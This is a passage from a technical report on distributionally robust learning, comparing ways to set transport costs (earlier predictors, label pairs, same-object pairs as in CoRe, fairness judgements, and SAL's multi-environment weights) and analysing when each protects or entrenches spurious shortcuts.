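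A practitioner with less confidence in θ can replace the infinite price with λ(θᵀ(x − x'))². The penalty becomes

√δ · √(βᵀ(I − θθᵀ/(‖θ‖² + 1/λ))β).

For θ = (1, 0, 0), the quantity under the second square root is β₁²/(1 + λ) + β₂² + β₃². The transport cost gives the first feature a weight of 1 + λ, so λ = 0 gives the isotropic cost and a large λ comes close to an infinite weight.

### Three simulations with few examples

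The paper tests these costs in three simulations. In each, the earlier predictors come from larger source datasets, with 800 examples in the first two simulations. The correlation between the true coefficients of the old and new tasks varies between settings. The table shows results for the smallest new datasets, averaged over 100 runs. The first two rows give classification accuracy and the others give R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. The last column shows methods that transfer knowledge without a transport cost.

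| Task | New examples | Correlation | Isotropic cost | θᵀx fixed | Other transfer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 20 | 0.30 | 0.565 | 0.587 | 0.585 |
| Classification | 20 | 0.95 | 0.565 | 0.817 | 0.800 |
| Regression | 50 | 0.30 | 0.108 | 0.585 | 0.391 |
| Regression | 50 | 0.95 | 0.108 | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| Three predictors, unequal weights | 50 | 0.70 | −0.584 | 0.560 | 0.578 |
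| Three predictors, unequal weights | 50 | 0.95 | −0.584 | 0.916 | 0.815 |
| Three predictors, equal weights | 50 | 0.70 | −2.837 | 0.565 | 0.628 |
| Three predictors, equal weights | 50 | 0.95 | −2.837 | 0.916 | 0.889 |

The weights in the last four rows measure how much each earlier task contributed to the new one. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always predicting the mean, which can easily happen with 150 features and 50 examples.

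An earlier predictor is most useful when new data are scarce. In the regression task with a correlation of 0.30, increasing the number of new examples to 90 raised R² to 0.758 with the isotropic cost and 0.806 with the score fixed. The finite penalty, tested only for regression, gave R² within 0.003 of the infinite penalty.

These simulations show that a related predictor can make up for a small sample. They don't test robustness to a shift, because the test examples come from the same distribution as the new training examples. Whether the same penalty helps after deployment depends on which features the earlier predictor used.

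### An earlier predictor can protect a shortcut

The running example shows how much the choice of θ matters. The table gives the solution for a large radius when the training data have α = 1.

| Earlier predictor θ | New predictor | Error in training | Error after reversal (α = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), based on the cause | S | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1), based on the shortcut | 0.67V | 0.67 | 6.00 |
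| (0.5, 0.5), ERM with α = 1 | 0.5S + 0.5V | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| (0.5, −0.5), ERM with α = −1 | −0.5S + 0.5V | 1.50 | 6.50 |

If θ uses only S, the penalty applies to V and moves the model towards the cause. If θ uses only V, the penalty applies to S, whose coefficient reaches zero at a radius of just 1/6. Robust training then produces a larger error after the reversal than ERM does.

If θ comes from an ERM fit to data with the same bias, robust training returns the ERM solution at every radius. That solution has the lowest training error, and its penalty is zero because its coefficients are a multiple of θ.

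In the last row, θ was the best linear predictor in a population with α = −1. The new data have α = 1, and the best multiple of θ for them has the opposite sign, so the new model reverses the weights on both V and S. The paper presents the free sign as protection against harmful transfer, and it can protect when the whole relation has flipped. Here only the relation with V has flipped, and the single number κ cannot correct the weight on V without also changing the weight on S.

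### Separate prices for several predictors

Wang, Si and Liu (2025), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend the method to several directions θⱼ, each with its own price λⱼ. For the squared Euclidean distance, the penalty is

√δ · min_κ √(‖β − Σⱼ κⱼθⱼ‖² + Σⱼ κⱼ²/λⱼ).

A direction with λⱼ = 0 gets no special treatment, and one with infinite λⱼ can be used without penalty. Cross-validation on the new data selects the λⱼ values, so an earlier predictor that doesn't help need not influence the fit.

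This work studies future populations, which the conference paper does not. It assumes that the coefficients in every population share a component in the span of the θⱼ and vary randomly around it, with variance τ² per direction inside the span and σ² per direction outside it. The theorems also assume that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They show that if τ² is small enough, a confidence region for the current coefficients is more likely to contain those of a future population when the transport cost along the θⱼ is infinite than when the cost is isotropic. Wang and colleagues note that the region becomes wider outside the span, so the better coverage can come with more uncertainty there.

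Their simulations include changes in the coefficients after training, which is a more relevant test of distribution shift than the three earlier simulations. Across 12 settings with many earlier predictors, the average error in future populations was 1.716, 25.7% lower than with an isotropic cost and 16.0% lower than with the best competing method. But the future coefficients were generated around a shared component in the span of the θⱼ, so the simulations did not test what happens if the earlier predictors share a shortcut.

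Wang and colleagues also predicted the levels of nine proteins in human bone marrow cells from the activity of 400 genes. They had 360 cells for training and validation, and earlier predictors trained on four other batches of 2,500 to 3,000 cells each. For more than half of the proteins, their method's R² was over 0.1 higher than with the isotropic cost. The test cells came from the same batches as the training cells, so this result again measures learning from a small sample. In a second test, they built the directions from predictors of the other eight proteins instead, and their method did best on eight of the nine.

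Cross-validation cannot reject a shortcut that works in the current data, as V does in the running example while α = 1. Predictors from different populations contain more information, but the result depends on how the practitioner combines them. ERM gives (0.5, 0.5) when α = 1 and (0.5, −0.5) when α = −1. Assigning infinite transport cost to both directions would forbid every move and give ERM again, whereas assigning it only to their average, (0.5, 0), protects S alone. The average gives V no weight only because the two coefficients on V cancel. With populations at α = 1 and α = 0.5, the average would be (0.65, 0.45), which still gives V a large weight.

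## Costs learned from pairs of examples

A practitioner who cannot name a sensitive direction may still have pairs of examples that reveal it. Label pairs are pairs of examples marked as having the same label or different labels. Same-object pairs are two records of the same thing, such as two photographs of one person. When a spurious feature predicts the label well in training, learning from label pairs gives it a high transport cost, while learning from same-object pairs gives it a low one, provided the feature varies between the two records.

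### Prices from labels

Blanchet and colleagues learn the matrix Λ of the Mahalanobis cost from the training labels. They standardise the features, collect same-label pairs that are also near neighbours, collect different-label pairs, and solve

min_{Λ ⪰ 0} Σ_same (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀΛ(xᵢ − xⱼ)  subject to  Σ_diff (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀΛ(xᵢ − xⱼ) ≥ 1.

Here Λ ⪰ 0 means that no move has a negative cost. The solution keeps same-label pairs close together and different-label pairs apart, and the 1 only sets the scale. Blanchet and colleagues credit the approach to *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information* by Xing, Jordan and colleagues (2002), who wanted to let users of clustering algorithms indicate which items they consider similar.

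Suppose that the label depends on x₁ and that x₂ is noise. The learned transport cost is high for changes in x₁ and low for changes in x₂, so the adversary mostly moves x₂ and the model learns to ignore it. This protects the model against fitting noise in a small sample, and the experiments measure that protection. Blanchet and colleagues trained logistic regression on 20 to 150 examples from each of six public datasets, and repeated this for 200 random splits into training and test data. The table compares their method with logistic regression under an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients.

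| Dataset | Features | Training examples | Test loss, L1 | Test loss, learned cost | Accuracy (%), L1 | Accuracy (%), learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 30 | 40 | 0.428 | 0.126 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| BN | 4 | 20 | 0.340 | 0.275 | 93.0 | 91.9 |
| QSAR | 30 | 80 | 0.755 | 0.557 | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| Magic | 10 | 30 | 0.610 | 0.571 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| MB | 20 | 30 | 0.910 | 0.613 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
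| SB | 56 | 150 | 0.588 | 0.333 | 81.1 | 88.7 |

The learned cost lowered the test loss on all six datasets and raised accuracy on four. Some of this gain may come from the change of norm rather than from learning the cost, because the L1 penalty corresponds to a cost based on the largest change in any feature, and there was no baseline with an isotropic Euclidean cost. The random splits gave the training and test data the same distribution, so the results do not measure robustness to a shift.

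Some pairs may be misleading, for example because a label is wrong. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore assume that only a share α of the pairs is reliable, and minimise the worst case over all possible choices of the reliable pairs. Their algorithm repeatedly selects the α share of same-label pairs that lie furthest apart under the current Λ and the α share of different-label pairs that lie closest together, then solves the original problem for the selected pairs. (Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, use α for the unreliable share, so their formulas contain 1 − α.) With α = 90%, the average test loss on the six datasets was the same as or slightly lower than without this selection, and it varied less between splits. With α = 50%, the average test loss was slightly higher.

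### Why label pairs protect a shortcut

The learned prices have a simple form when Λ is diagonal. Let aⱼ be the total squared difference in feature j over the same-label pairs, and bⱼ the total over the different-label pairs. The problem becomes a linear programme:

min Σⱼ λⱼaⱼ  subject to  Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ ≥ 1 and λⱼ ≥ 0.

Each term λⱼaⱼ equals λⱼbⱼ times the ratio aⱼ/bⱼ, so the objective cannot be lower than the smallest ratio. It reaches this minimum if λⱼ is 1/bⱼ for the feature with the smallest ratio and zero for all other features. That feature best separates the labels in training. The others can shift at zero transport cost, which puts an infinite penalty on their coefficients.

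The following example was calculated for this report. Let the label T be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The stable feature S is T plus normal noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature V is T plus independent normal noise of variance ¼. The table gives the average squared difference in each feature, after standardising, for random pairs from the same class and from different classes.

| Feature | Same-label pairs | Different-label pairs | Ratio |
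|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| V | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.11 |

V has the smaller ratio, so only V gets a positive transport cost. Restricting the same-label pairs to near neighbours does not change this. If the neighbours are so close that they differ equally in both features, V still has the smaller ratio because it differs more than S between the classes.

A robust model trained with these transport costs has to classify by V alone. Its accuracy is 97.7% in training and 2.3% after V's relation to the label reverses. ERM classifies by the sign of S + 4V and has accuracies of 98.7% and 9.0%, so the learned cost does worse than ERM in both cases. A rule that used S alone would be 84.1% accurate in both.

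If Λ can have off-diagonal entries, the same argument applies to directions instead of features. The transport cost penalizes only movement along a single direction u, and the robust model's coefficients must be a multiple of u. When the pairs in this example are chosen at random, u is the direction of S + 4V, so the robust model classifies exactly as ERM does.

The penalty formula of Blanchet and colleagues requires a positive definite Λ, so it does not cover a solution that weights only one direction. Such a solution arises partly because the constraint uses squared distances. If the constraint instead sets a minimum for the sum of the unsquared distances, several features can have positive weights. In the diagonal example, S would then get a positive weight, but one far too small to matter.

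The main problem is that the pairs contain no information about what may shift, and a different constraint cannot fix this. The robust variant does not add that information either. It allows for unreliable pairs, but a waterbird over water and a landbird over land form a correct different-label pair.

### Two pictures of the same object

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use pairs that share an identity as well as a label. Their causal model has a hidden domain D, such as the place where the photographs were taken, and an identifier ID for the object in the picture:

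- Y depends on D.
- ID depends on Y, or Y on ID.
- The core features are a fixed function of Y and ID.
- The style features depend on Y, ID and noise, plus an intervention Δ whose distribution can differ between domains.
- The image depends on the core and style features.

In this report's terms, the core features are stable and the style features may be spurious. Two images with the same Y and ID have identical core features, so any difference between them comes from style. Training the model does not require observing or identifying the style features.

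The method, conditional variance regularisation (CoRe), penalises a model f for giving different predictions within such a group. Let the groups be G₁, …, G_m, and let μⱼ be the mean prediction in group j. Training minimises the average loss plus λ times

(1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Gⱼ|) Σ_{i∈Gⱼ} (f(xᵢ) − μⱼ)².

An image without a partner forms a group of one and adds nothing to the sum, so most of the training set can be single images. For classification, f is the logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Other versions of the penalty use the variance of the loss rather than of the prediction, or use a standard deviation instead of the variance.

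The aim is robustness over a ball of distributions F that keep the labels and identities of the training distribution F₀:

D_style(F₀, F) = E[W(style | Y, ID)] ≤ ξ.

W is the transport distance between the old and new distributions of style for one object, with the inverse-covariance prices described earlier.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem covers logistic regression when shifts in style can be arbitrarily large. It assumes that the style features enter the image linearly and that each of the q style features changes the image in its own way. It also assumes that small style values occur with positive density for every object, and that the number of grouped examples is at least q with probability approaching 1. As the sample grows, the worst-case loss of CoRe with an infinite λ approaches the lowest worst-case loss that any logistic model can achieve, while ERM's worst-case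 loss is infinite.

CoRe succeeds here because an infinite penalty only permits classifiers that give all images in a group the same logit. With enough groups, the differences within them span every style direction, so the classifier has to ignore style.

The second theorem concerns small shifts and general losses. It assumes that the expected loss is a smooth function of a constant shift in style, with bounded second derivatives, and that the variance of style within an object is at most ζ in any direction. Then

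sup_F E_F[ℓ] = E_{F₀}[ℓ] + √ξ · E[sd(ℓ | Y, ID)] + O(max{ξ, ζ}),

where sd is the standard deviation of the loss among images of the same object. This suggests setting λ = √ξ.

If a loss changes at a limited rate as style changes, its standard deviation is at most a multiple of √ζ, so the penalty in this formula is at most a multiple of √(ξζ). Since √(ξζ) never exceeds max{ξ, ζ}, the theorem does not rule out an error term as large as the penalty.

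The average of the standard deviations is also slightly too small. The budget ξ limits only the average cost, so the adversary can use more of it on objects whose loss is more sensitive to style. To first order, the worst case contains the square root of the average variance, which is larger than the average standard deviation unless all objects have the same standard deviation.

### The within-object covariance as a price matrix

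For a linear predictor, the link to transport costs is exact. The derivation is this text's own. If f(x) = βᵀx, the variance of the prediction for one object is βᵀCβ, where C is the covariance of the features among images of that object. Let Σ be the average of these covariances. The conditional variance penalty is then

βᵀΣβ,

up to a constant factor that λ absorbs. The dual penalty for a Mahalanobis cost contains βᵀΛ⁻¹β, so the two agree if

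Λ = Σ⁻¹.

The transport cost is low along directions that vary a lot between pictures of the same object and infinite along directions that never vary. For squared error, the exact dual penalty for this cost is √δ · √(βᵀΣβ), while λβᵀΣβ gives a ridge regression with the same feature weights.

In the running example, suppose each object has fixed values of S and Y, and each new record of it draws a new η. Across records of the same object, S is constant and V has variance 1. The penalty is therefore β_V², and the corresponding transport cost puts infinite weight on changes in S and weight 1 on changes in V. This is the restricted cost from the earlier sections, where someone had to name V as the suspect feature. Here the pairs identify V, even though α equals 1 in all of the training data.

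However, the pairs only show how much V varies for a given object, and the link between V and Y may change by much more than that. If η had a variance of 0.01, the weight on V would be 100. Reversing α would then have a transport cost of 800 instead of 8, and V would keep a positive coefficient up to a radius of 100. In the extreme case, a photographer takes both pictures of each bird in the same place. The background then has no variance within pairs, so it gets an infinite weight, just as the bird does.

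### Glasses and image quality

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested the penalty on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell whether a person wears glasses. In the training set, they compressed the images of people with glasses more strongly, which lowered the image quality, and left the other images unchanged. The difference is barely visible to people. They compressed one test set in the same way, and in another they compressed the images of people without glasses instead.

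A small neural network trained with ERM and a ridge penalty had an error of 2% on the first test set and 65% on the second. With CoRe, which grouped photographs of the same person wearing glasses (5,000 grouped examples in a training set of 20,000), the errors were 13% and 28%. The CoRe penalty removed more than half of the error after the reversal, but it made the model much less accurate when nothing changed. The remaining gap between the two test sets suggests that the network still used image quality to some extent.

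They then replaced these groups of photographs of one person with pairs that contained one image at two levels of compression. The error on the reversed test set fell to 13%. Photographs of one person also differ in pose, lighting and other ways, so they isolate image quality less well. Adding the compressed copies to the training set without the penalty made no noticeable difference, because the copies all show glasses and have low quality, like the originals.

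The table shows this experiment and three others, with the error in percent when the spurious relation stays the same and when it changes.

| Task | Spurious feature | Grouped examples | ERM, same | ERM, changed | CoRe, same | CoRe, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or none | Image quality | 5,000 | 2 | 65 | 13 | 28 |
| Man or woman | Glasses | 500 | 2 | 39 | 6 | 24 |
| Adult or child (stick figures) | Movement | 50 | 3 | 41 | 4 | 9 |
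| Horse or elephant | Colour | 250 | 24 | 52 | 30 | 30 |

Fifty pairs were enough for the stick figures, alongside a training set of 20,000 images. Each pair showed the same figure in slightly different positions.

As a control in the second task, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also grouped all images with the same label, whoever they showed, and penalised the variance within those two groups. This gave no improvement over ERM on the changed test set. As expected from the analysis of label pairs, shrinking the differences between same-label examples was not enough, and the benefit depended on grouping images of the same person. It also depended on which people were grouped, since CoRe's error on the changed test set was 36% instead of 24% when the grouped photographs showed only men.

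### Pairs that people judge comparable

Many datasets do not contain the same object twice, but people can often say which examples a model should treat alike. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, learn transport costs from such judgements, for use with SenSR. They write the representation of an example as

φ = Au + Bv + noise,

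where u contains sensitive attributes and v contains attributes relevant to the task. Comparable examples have similar values of v, so most of the variation among them lies in the directions given by A.

Their first method, FACE, works like SenSR's treatment of names. In the transport cost, it gives weight 0 to the k directions in which comparable examples vary most and weight 1 to all perpendicular directions. The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ varies the weights more gradually. If comparable examples have variance 4 in a sensitive direction and 1 in a relevant one, Σ⁻¹ gives weights of 0.25 and 1, while FACE with k = 1 gives 0 and 1.

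The difference matters when people choose the groups badly. If the variance in the relevant direction were 5 instead of 1, FACE would make the relevant direction free and protect the sensitive one, while the inverse covariance would give them similar prices of 0.2 and 0.25. Mukherjee and colleagues bound the error in the learned matrix by a term that shrinks with more data plus a bias of

1/(R − 1),

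where R is the smallest variance in any sensitive direction divided by the largest variance from relevant attributes and noise. This bias does not shrink with more data. Since two matrices of this kind can never differ by more than 1, the bound is informative only if R is above 2.

The second method, EXPLORE, also uses pairs that people consider incomparable. It assumes that a person calls a pair comparable with probability

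2/(1 + e^d), where d = (φ − φ')ᵀΛ(φ − φ'),

and chooses the Λ that makes the observed judgements most likely. Identical examples are comparable with probability 1, and the probability falls to 0.54 at d = 1 and 0.09 at d = 3. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when people can supply uniform groups and EXPLORE when the judgements are noisy.

Other work uses different kinds of judgement. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) learns a metric from absolute ratings of individuals. People find relative judgements easier to make, but absolute ones may already exist in past records. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) applies Bradley–Terry models, a standard statistical tool for paired comparisons, to the same problem.

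Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on word embeddings with ten standard association tests. Three measure harmless associations, such as between flowers and pleasant words, and seven measure biases, such as between European-American names and pleasant words. FACE learned from 1,200 baby names. EXPLORE learned from pairs of those names, labeled comparable, and pairs of one positive and one negative word, labeled incomparable. Under each learned metric (with 50 free directions for FACE), five of the seven biases were no longer statistically significant, while the three harmless associations remained.

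Neither method removed the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female terms. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding comparable pairs of gendered words, since names alone may not cover this direction. Photographs taken in one place have the same limitation, because a learned cost can allow shifts only in the directions in which the paired examples differ.

In a second experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues used labels to form pairs from the income data in the previous section. Two people counted as comparable if they were in the same income class and had different genders, and as incomparable if they were in different income classes. After learning Λ from these pairs, they also set the transport cost along the direction that predicts gender to zero, as SenSR does. Balanced accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 78.9% for the original SenSR, and consistency on the spouse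 test was 96.6%, compared with 93.4%. However, apart from the condition on gender, the pairs depend only on income labels, so shifts in a feature that predicts income through a shortcut unrelated to gender would still have a high transport cost.

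## Costs learned from several training environments

Practitioners without same-object pairs may still have data from several environments, such as hospitals, countries or decades. If a feature's relation to the target differs between environments, a model that relies on the feature will usually have a higher loss in some of them than in others. Stable Adversarial Learning (SAL), a method by Liu and colleagues, uses these differences in loss to set the transport cost.

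### Weights that even out the losses

SAL gives each feature j a weight wⱼ and uses the cost

c = Σⱼ wⱼ² (xⱼ − x'ⱼ)² + ∞ · 1{y ≠ y'}.

As before, every weight is at least 1 and the smallest is exactly 1. The method relies on the stability assumption from the first section, but the practitioner does not have to say which features are stable. Ideally, training raises the weights on the stable features S and leaves those on the other features V close to 1.

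Let θ(w) be the model that robust training produces with weights w, and let L_e(θ) be its average loss in environment e. With E training environments, SAL chooses the weights that minimise

R(w) = (1/E) Σ_e L_e(θ(w)) + τ · [max_e L_e(θ(w)) − min_e L_e(θ(w))].

The first term is the average loss, and the second is τ times the largest gap between two environments. (Liu and colleagues write α for τ, but here α is the link from Y to V.)

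Suppose the running example has two training environments of equal size, with α = 1 and α = 0. ERM on the pooled data gives 0.86S + 0.29V, with errors of 0.61 and 1.10. Their average is 0.86 and their gap is 0.49. S alone has an error of 1 in both environments, so its average is higher but its gap is zero. For τ = 0.5 or more, S alone has the lowest R of any linear predictor. With a large radius, SAL can get close to it by giving S a very high weight in the transport cost.

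With two environments and τ = 0.5, R is the larger of the two losses. If τ is higher, the smaller loss enters R with a negative sign, so a model can lower R by doing worse in its best environment. With E environments, this happens once τ exceeds 1/E.

### The alternating updates

The weights affect R only through the trained model, and retraining the model for every possible set of weights would be too expensive. SAL therefore starts with all weights at 1 and alternates between two stages:

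1. Update θ for several steps with w fixed, using the fixed-multiplier method of Sinha and colleagues with multiplier γ.
2. Update w for several steps by gradient descent on R, then project the result back onto the allowed weights.

The first stage pools all the data, so larger environments have more influence on θ. The second stage weights every environment equally.

To find out how R depends on w, Liu and colleagues use the chain rule:

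∂R/∂w = (∂R/∂θ) · (∂θ/∂X̃) · (∂X̃/∂w),

where X̃ stands for the moved examples. Raising the weight on a feature shortens the adversary's moves in that feature, the shorter moves change the trained model, and the new model has different losses. The first factor is an ordinary gradient. The other two are approximations that SAL accumulates during training:

∂θ/∂X̃ ≈ −ε_θ Σ_t ∂(∇_θ L)/∂X̃

∂X̃/∂w ≈ −2ε_x γ Σ_t Diag(X̃ᵗ − X),

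where ε_θ and ε_x are the step sizes for the model and for the moves. Each sum adds the direct effects of the individual steps but ignores how an early step changes the later ones.

The second formula also lacks a factor of 2wⱼ. With the stated cost, the pull on feature j is 2γwⱼ²(x̃ⱼ − xⱼ), and its derivative with respect to wⱼ contains 4γwⱼ where the published formula has 2γ. The published formula would match a cost that used wⱼ instead of wⱼ². Because the missing factor is positive, omitting it does not change the sign of any weight's direct effect, but it does change how fast the weights grow relative to one another.

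In *Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training*, the journal extension of the method, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) compared the approximate gradient with 1,000 random directions. A step along the approximate gradient reduced R more than a step along 99.4% of the random directions. This is weaker evidence of precision than it may seem, because with ten features and small steps, any direction within about 44 degrees of the true gradient would do as well.

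### Simulated shifts

Liu and colleagues compare SAL with ERM, with isotropic Wasserstein training and with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues. IRM also uses several environments, but it has no adversary. For a linear model it minimises

Σ_e L_e(θ) + λ Σ_e (d/du L_e(uθ) at u = 1)².

The penalty is zero if no environment's loss would fall when all predictions were scaled slightly up or down.

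The first test is the regression described earlier, in which a larger radius reduced SAL's coefficient on V but hardly changed the one on S. The training set has 180 examples with α = 1 and 20 with α = −0.1, and α ranges from −2 to 2 in the test environments. At a radius of 20, SAL had the lowest average error, and its error varied the least across the test environments. The error of isotropic training varied less than that of ERM.

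In the second test, the spurious relation comes from the selection of examples. The target is a linear function of several stable features plus the product of three of them, and V is initially independent of all of them. The simulation then keeps each example with probability

|r|^(−5|f(S) − sign(r)·V|),

where f(S) is the target without noise. With r = 1.7, an example in which V equals f(S) always stays, and one in which they differ by 1 stays 7% of the time. Larger values of r create a stronger correlation, and negative values reverse it.

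Here the stability assumption holds, because the selection does not depend on the noise in Y. V is useful only because the linear model cannot represent the product of the three features. Most of the training data have a positive r, and 100 examples in each setting below have r = −1.1. The table gives the average error over ten test environments with r from −3 to 3, with the standard deviation across environments in brackets. The last two rows come from the journal extension.

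| Spurious features | r in training | Examples | ERM | Isotropic cost | IRM | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2,000 | 0.484 (0.058) | 0.482 (0.044) | 0.475 (0.014) | 0.450 (0.019) |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2,000 | 0.561 (0.124) | 0.550 (0.114) | 0.464 (0.015) | 0.449 (0.015) |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2,000 | 0.572 (0.140) | 0.532 (0.112) | 0.477 (0.015) | 0.452 (0.017) |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 0.440 (0.069) | 0.433 (0.058) | 0.458 (0.007) | 0.415 (0.019) |
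| 3 | 2.0 | 4,000 | 0.489 (0.133) | 0.481 (0.122) | 0.458 (0.008) | 0.411 (0.016) |

SAL has the lowest average error in every row. With one spurious feature, most of its advantage over ERM comes from using the second environment at all, since IRM achieves much of the same improvement. With three spurious features, SAL's lead over IRM is larger, although IRM's errors are more even.

The comparison with the isotropic cost may be less fair, because the search for its radius covered values from 1 to 100 and smaller values might have worked better. Liu and colleagues also ran a classification version of this test with radii from 0.01 to 10. Confidence here is the average probability a model assigns to the class it predicts.

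| Radius | Isotropic accuracy | Isotropic confidence | SAL accuracy | SAL confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.765 | 0.702 | 0.799 | 0.759 |
| 0.1 | 0.581 | 0.585 | 0.812 | 0.785 |
| 1 | 0.377 | 0.529 | 0.818 | 0.811 |
| 10 | 0.361 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 0.817 |

The isotropic model was most accurate at the smallest radius, and its accuracy had already collapsed at a radius of 1. SAL did better at every radius, so choosing a better one from those tested would have narrowed the difference but not removed it. The paper describes the isotropic model as guessing randomly at large radii, but its accuracy of 36% is worse than random guessing.

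### Effects of the target

In the third simulation, V is an effect of Y, as in the running example. The noise in V has a standard deviation of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 in the three training environments, and between 3 and 15 in the seven test environments, so the link between V and Y becomes weaker than in training but never reverses. The distribution of S also changes. The first four error columns are for five stable and five spurious features, and the last is for nine stable features and one spurious one.

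| Method | Training, noise 0.2 | Training, noise 1 | Test, noise 3 | Test, noise 15 | Test, noise 15, one spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.281 | 0.341 | 0.461 | 0.824 | 0.580 |
| Isotropic cost | 0.282 | 0.399 | 0.599 | 1.165 | 0.596 |
| IRM | 0.287 | 0.329 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.394 |
| SAL | 0.324 | 0.331 | 0.357 | 0.458 | 0.294 |

SAL had the highest error where the spurious features were most informative and the lowest where they were least informative. Its errors in the three training environments were almost equal (0.324, 0.329 and 0.331), which is the aim of the objective. With five spurious features, the error still rose as V became noisier, so the model probably kept some weight on V. With one spurious feature, the error stayed between 0.284 and 0.294 in all ten environments.

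The isotropic cost did worse than ERM in every test environment, consistent with the earlier calculation that penalizing shifts in all features equally can increase reliance on V.

### House prices, incomes and coloured digits

Liu and colleagues also predicted house prices in King County, in the United States, from 17 features. They trained on houses built in the 1900s and 1910s and tested on six periods up to 2015. They assumed that changes in architectural fashion alter some relations between features and price. SAL had the lowest average error and the least variation between periods. It did worse than IRM and isotropic training in the first two periods, where the shift was small, but better than all the other methods from the third period on. IRM's errors stayed steady for four periods and then rose.

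Liu and colleagues split the census income data into ten environments by demographic attributes. They trained on 693 people from the first and 200 from the second. SAL made fewer errors than the other methods in the eight environments not used for training, but slightly more than some of those methods in the first environment.

SAL had lower errors on these two datasets under changes that the researchers did not construct. Nobody knows which features are stable in these datasets, so the results cannot show whether SAL gave high weights to the right ones.

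The task is to predict a binary label from the shape of a red or green digit, with colour as a known shortcut. Colour predicts the label perfectly in the first environment (20,000 images). This relation is reversed for 70% of the images in the second environment (500 images) and for all images in the test set. Liu and colleagues also flipped 20% of the labels at random. Test accuracy was 8.5% for ERM, 48% for the isotropic cost, 51% for IRM and 57% for SAL, compared with 50% for random guessing.

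SAL therefore avoided most of the harm from the colour without learning much about the digits. A classifier that recognised every digit would score about 80% if the test labels have the same noise. SAL and the isotropic method used 128 features that a neural network had extracted beforehand, whereas ERM and IRM trained the whole network, which may partly explain the difference between 57% and 51%.

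SAL assigns one weight to each feature after the features are extracted, so it cannot separate digit from colour if every feature mixes the two. Liu and colleagues leave combining SAL with representation learning to future work. The journal extension omits the coloured-digit test and adds no other image test.

### When even losses protect a shortcut

SAL cannot detect a spurious feature whose relation to the target was the same in all the training environments. If α = 1 everywhere in the running example and nothing else varies, the gap is zero for every model, so R contains only the average training loss. If the radius is also so large that a feature with weight 1 has almost no influence, a high weight on S leaves the predictor S, with an error of 1, while a high weight on V leaves 0.67V, with an error of 0.67. SAL would therefore put the high weight on V, the spurious feature.

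Differences between environments can also be misleading. If α stays at 1 but the noise ε in Y has variance 1 in environment A and 2 in environment B, with equal amounts of data from each, the best prediction of Y from S is still S in both. The last column gives the error after α changes to −1 in environment A.

| Predictor | Error in A | Error in B | Average | Gap | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
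| S alone | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ERM, 0.4S + 0.6V | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 4.36 |
| 0.71V | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 6.39 |

S alone has the largest gap because it cannot predict the extra noise in environment B. V is an effect of Y, so it contains that noise. If τ is at least 3.5 and the radius is at least 0.12, the best weights for R are infinite on V and 1 on S, and the resulting model is 0.71V. A larger τ, meant to make the model more stable, makes it depend entirely on the shortcut V.

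IRM avoids this mistake here because its penalty is zero for the predictor that uses S alone and positive for the other two. Scaling S up or down does not help in either environment, while the other two predictors would do better with smaller predictions in A and larger ones in B. When S has the same relation to the target in every environment, the best scaling is also the same in every environment, but the losses can still differ.

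This example violates the stability assumption, because V contains information about Y that S does not. But the assumption also fails in Liu and colleagues' first and third simulations, where they generate V from Y.

The journal extension offers a theorem for linear regression to justify the objective. The theorem assumes that dropping V raises the lowest achievable loss in each environment by at most p, and that every model with a positive coefficient on V has a gap of more than q between two training environments. Under these assumptions, the model with the lowest R does not use V if τ exceeds p/q. The second assumption excludes shortcuts that stay constant across the training environments, so the theorem does not answer the objection above.

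The second part of the assumption has a further problem. Losses change continuously with the coefficients. If every model with a positive coefficient on V, however small, has a gap above q, a model without V must therefore have a gap of at least q. Dropping V may not reduce the gap, so the stated condition on τ is not enough. The theorem would also need the assumptions that S alone has nearly equal losses in all environments and that the gap grows with the coefficient on V. Even then, a very small coefficient might remain.

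### Where the environments come from

SAL also requires an environment label for each example. The houses divided naturally by year of construction. Without such a variable, a random split would not help, because its parts differ only by chance.

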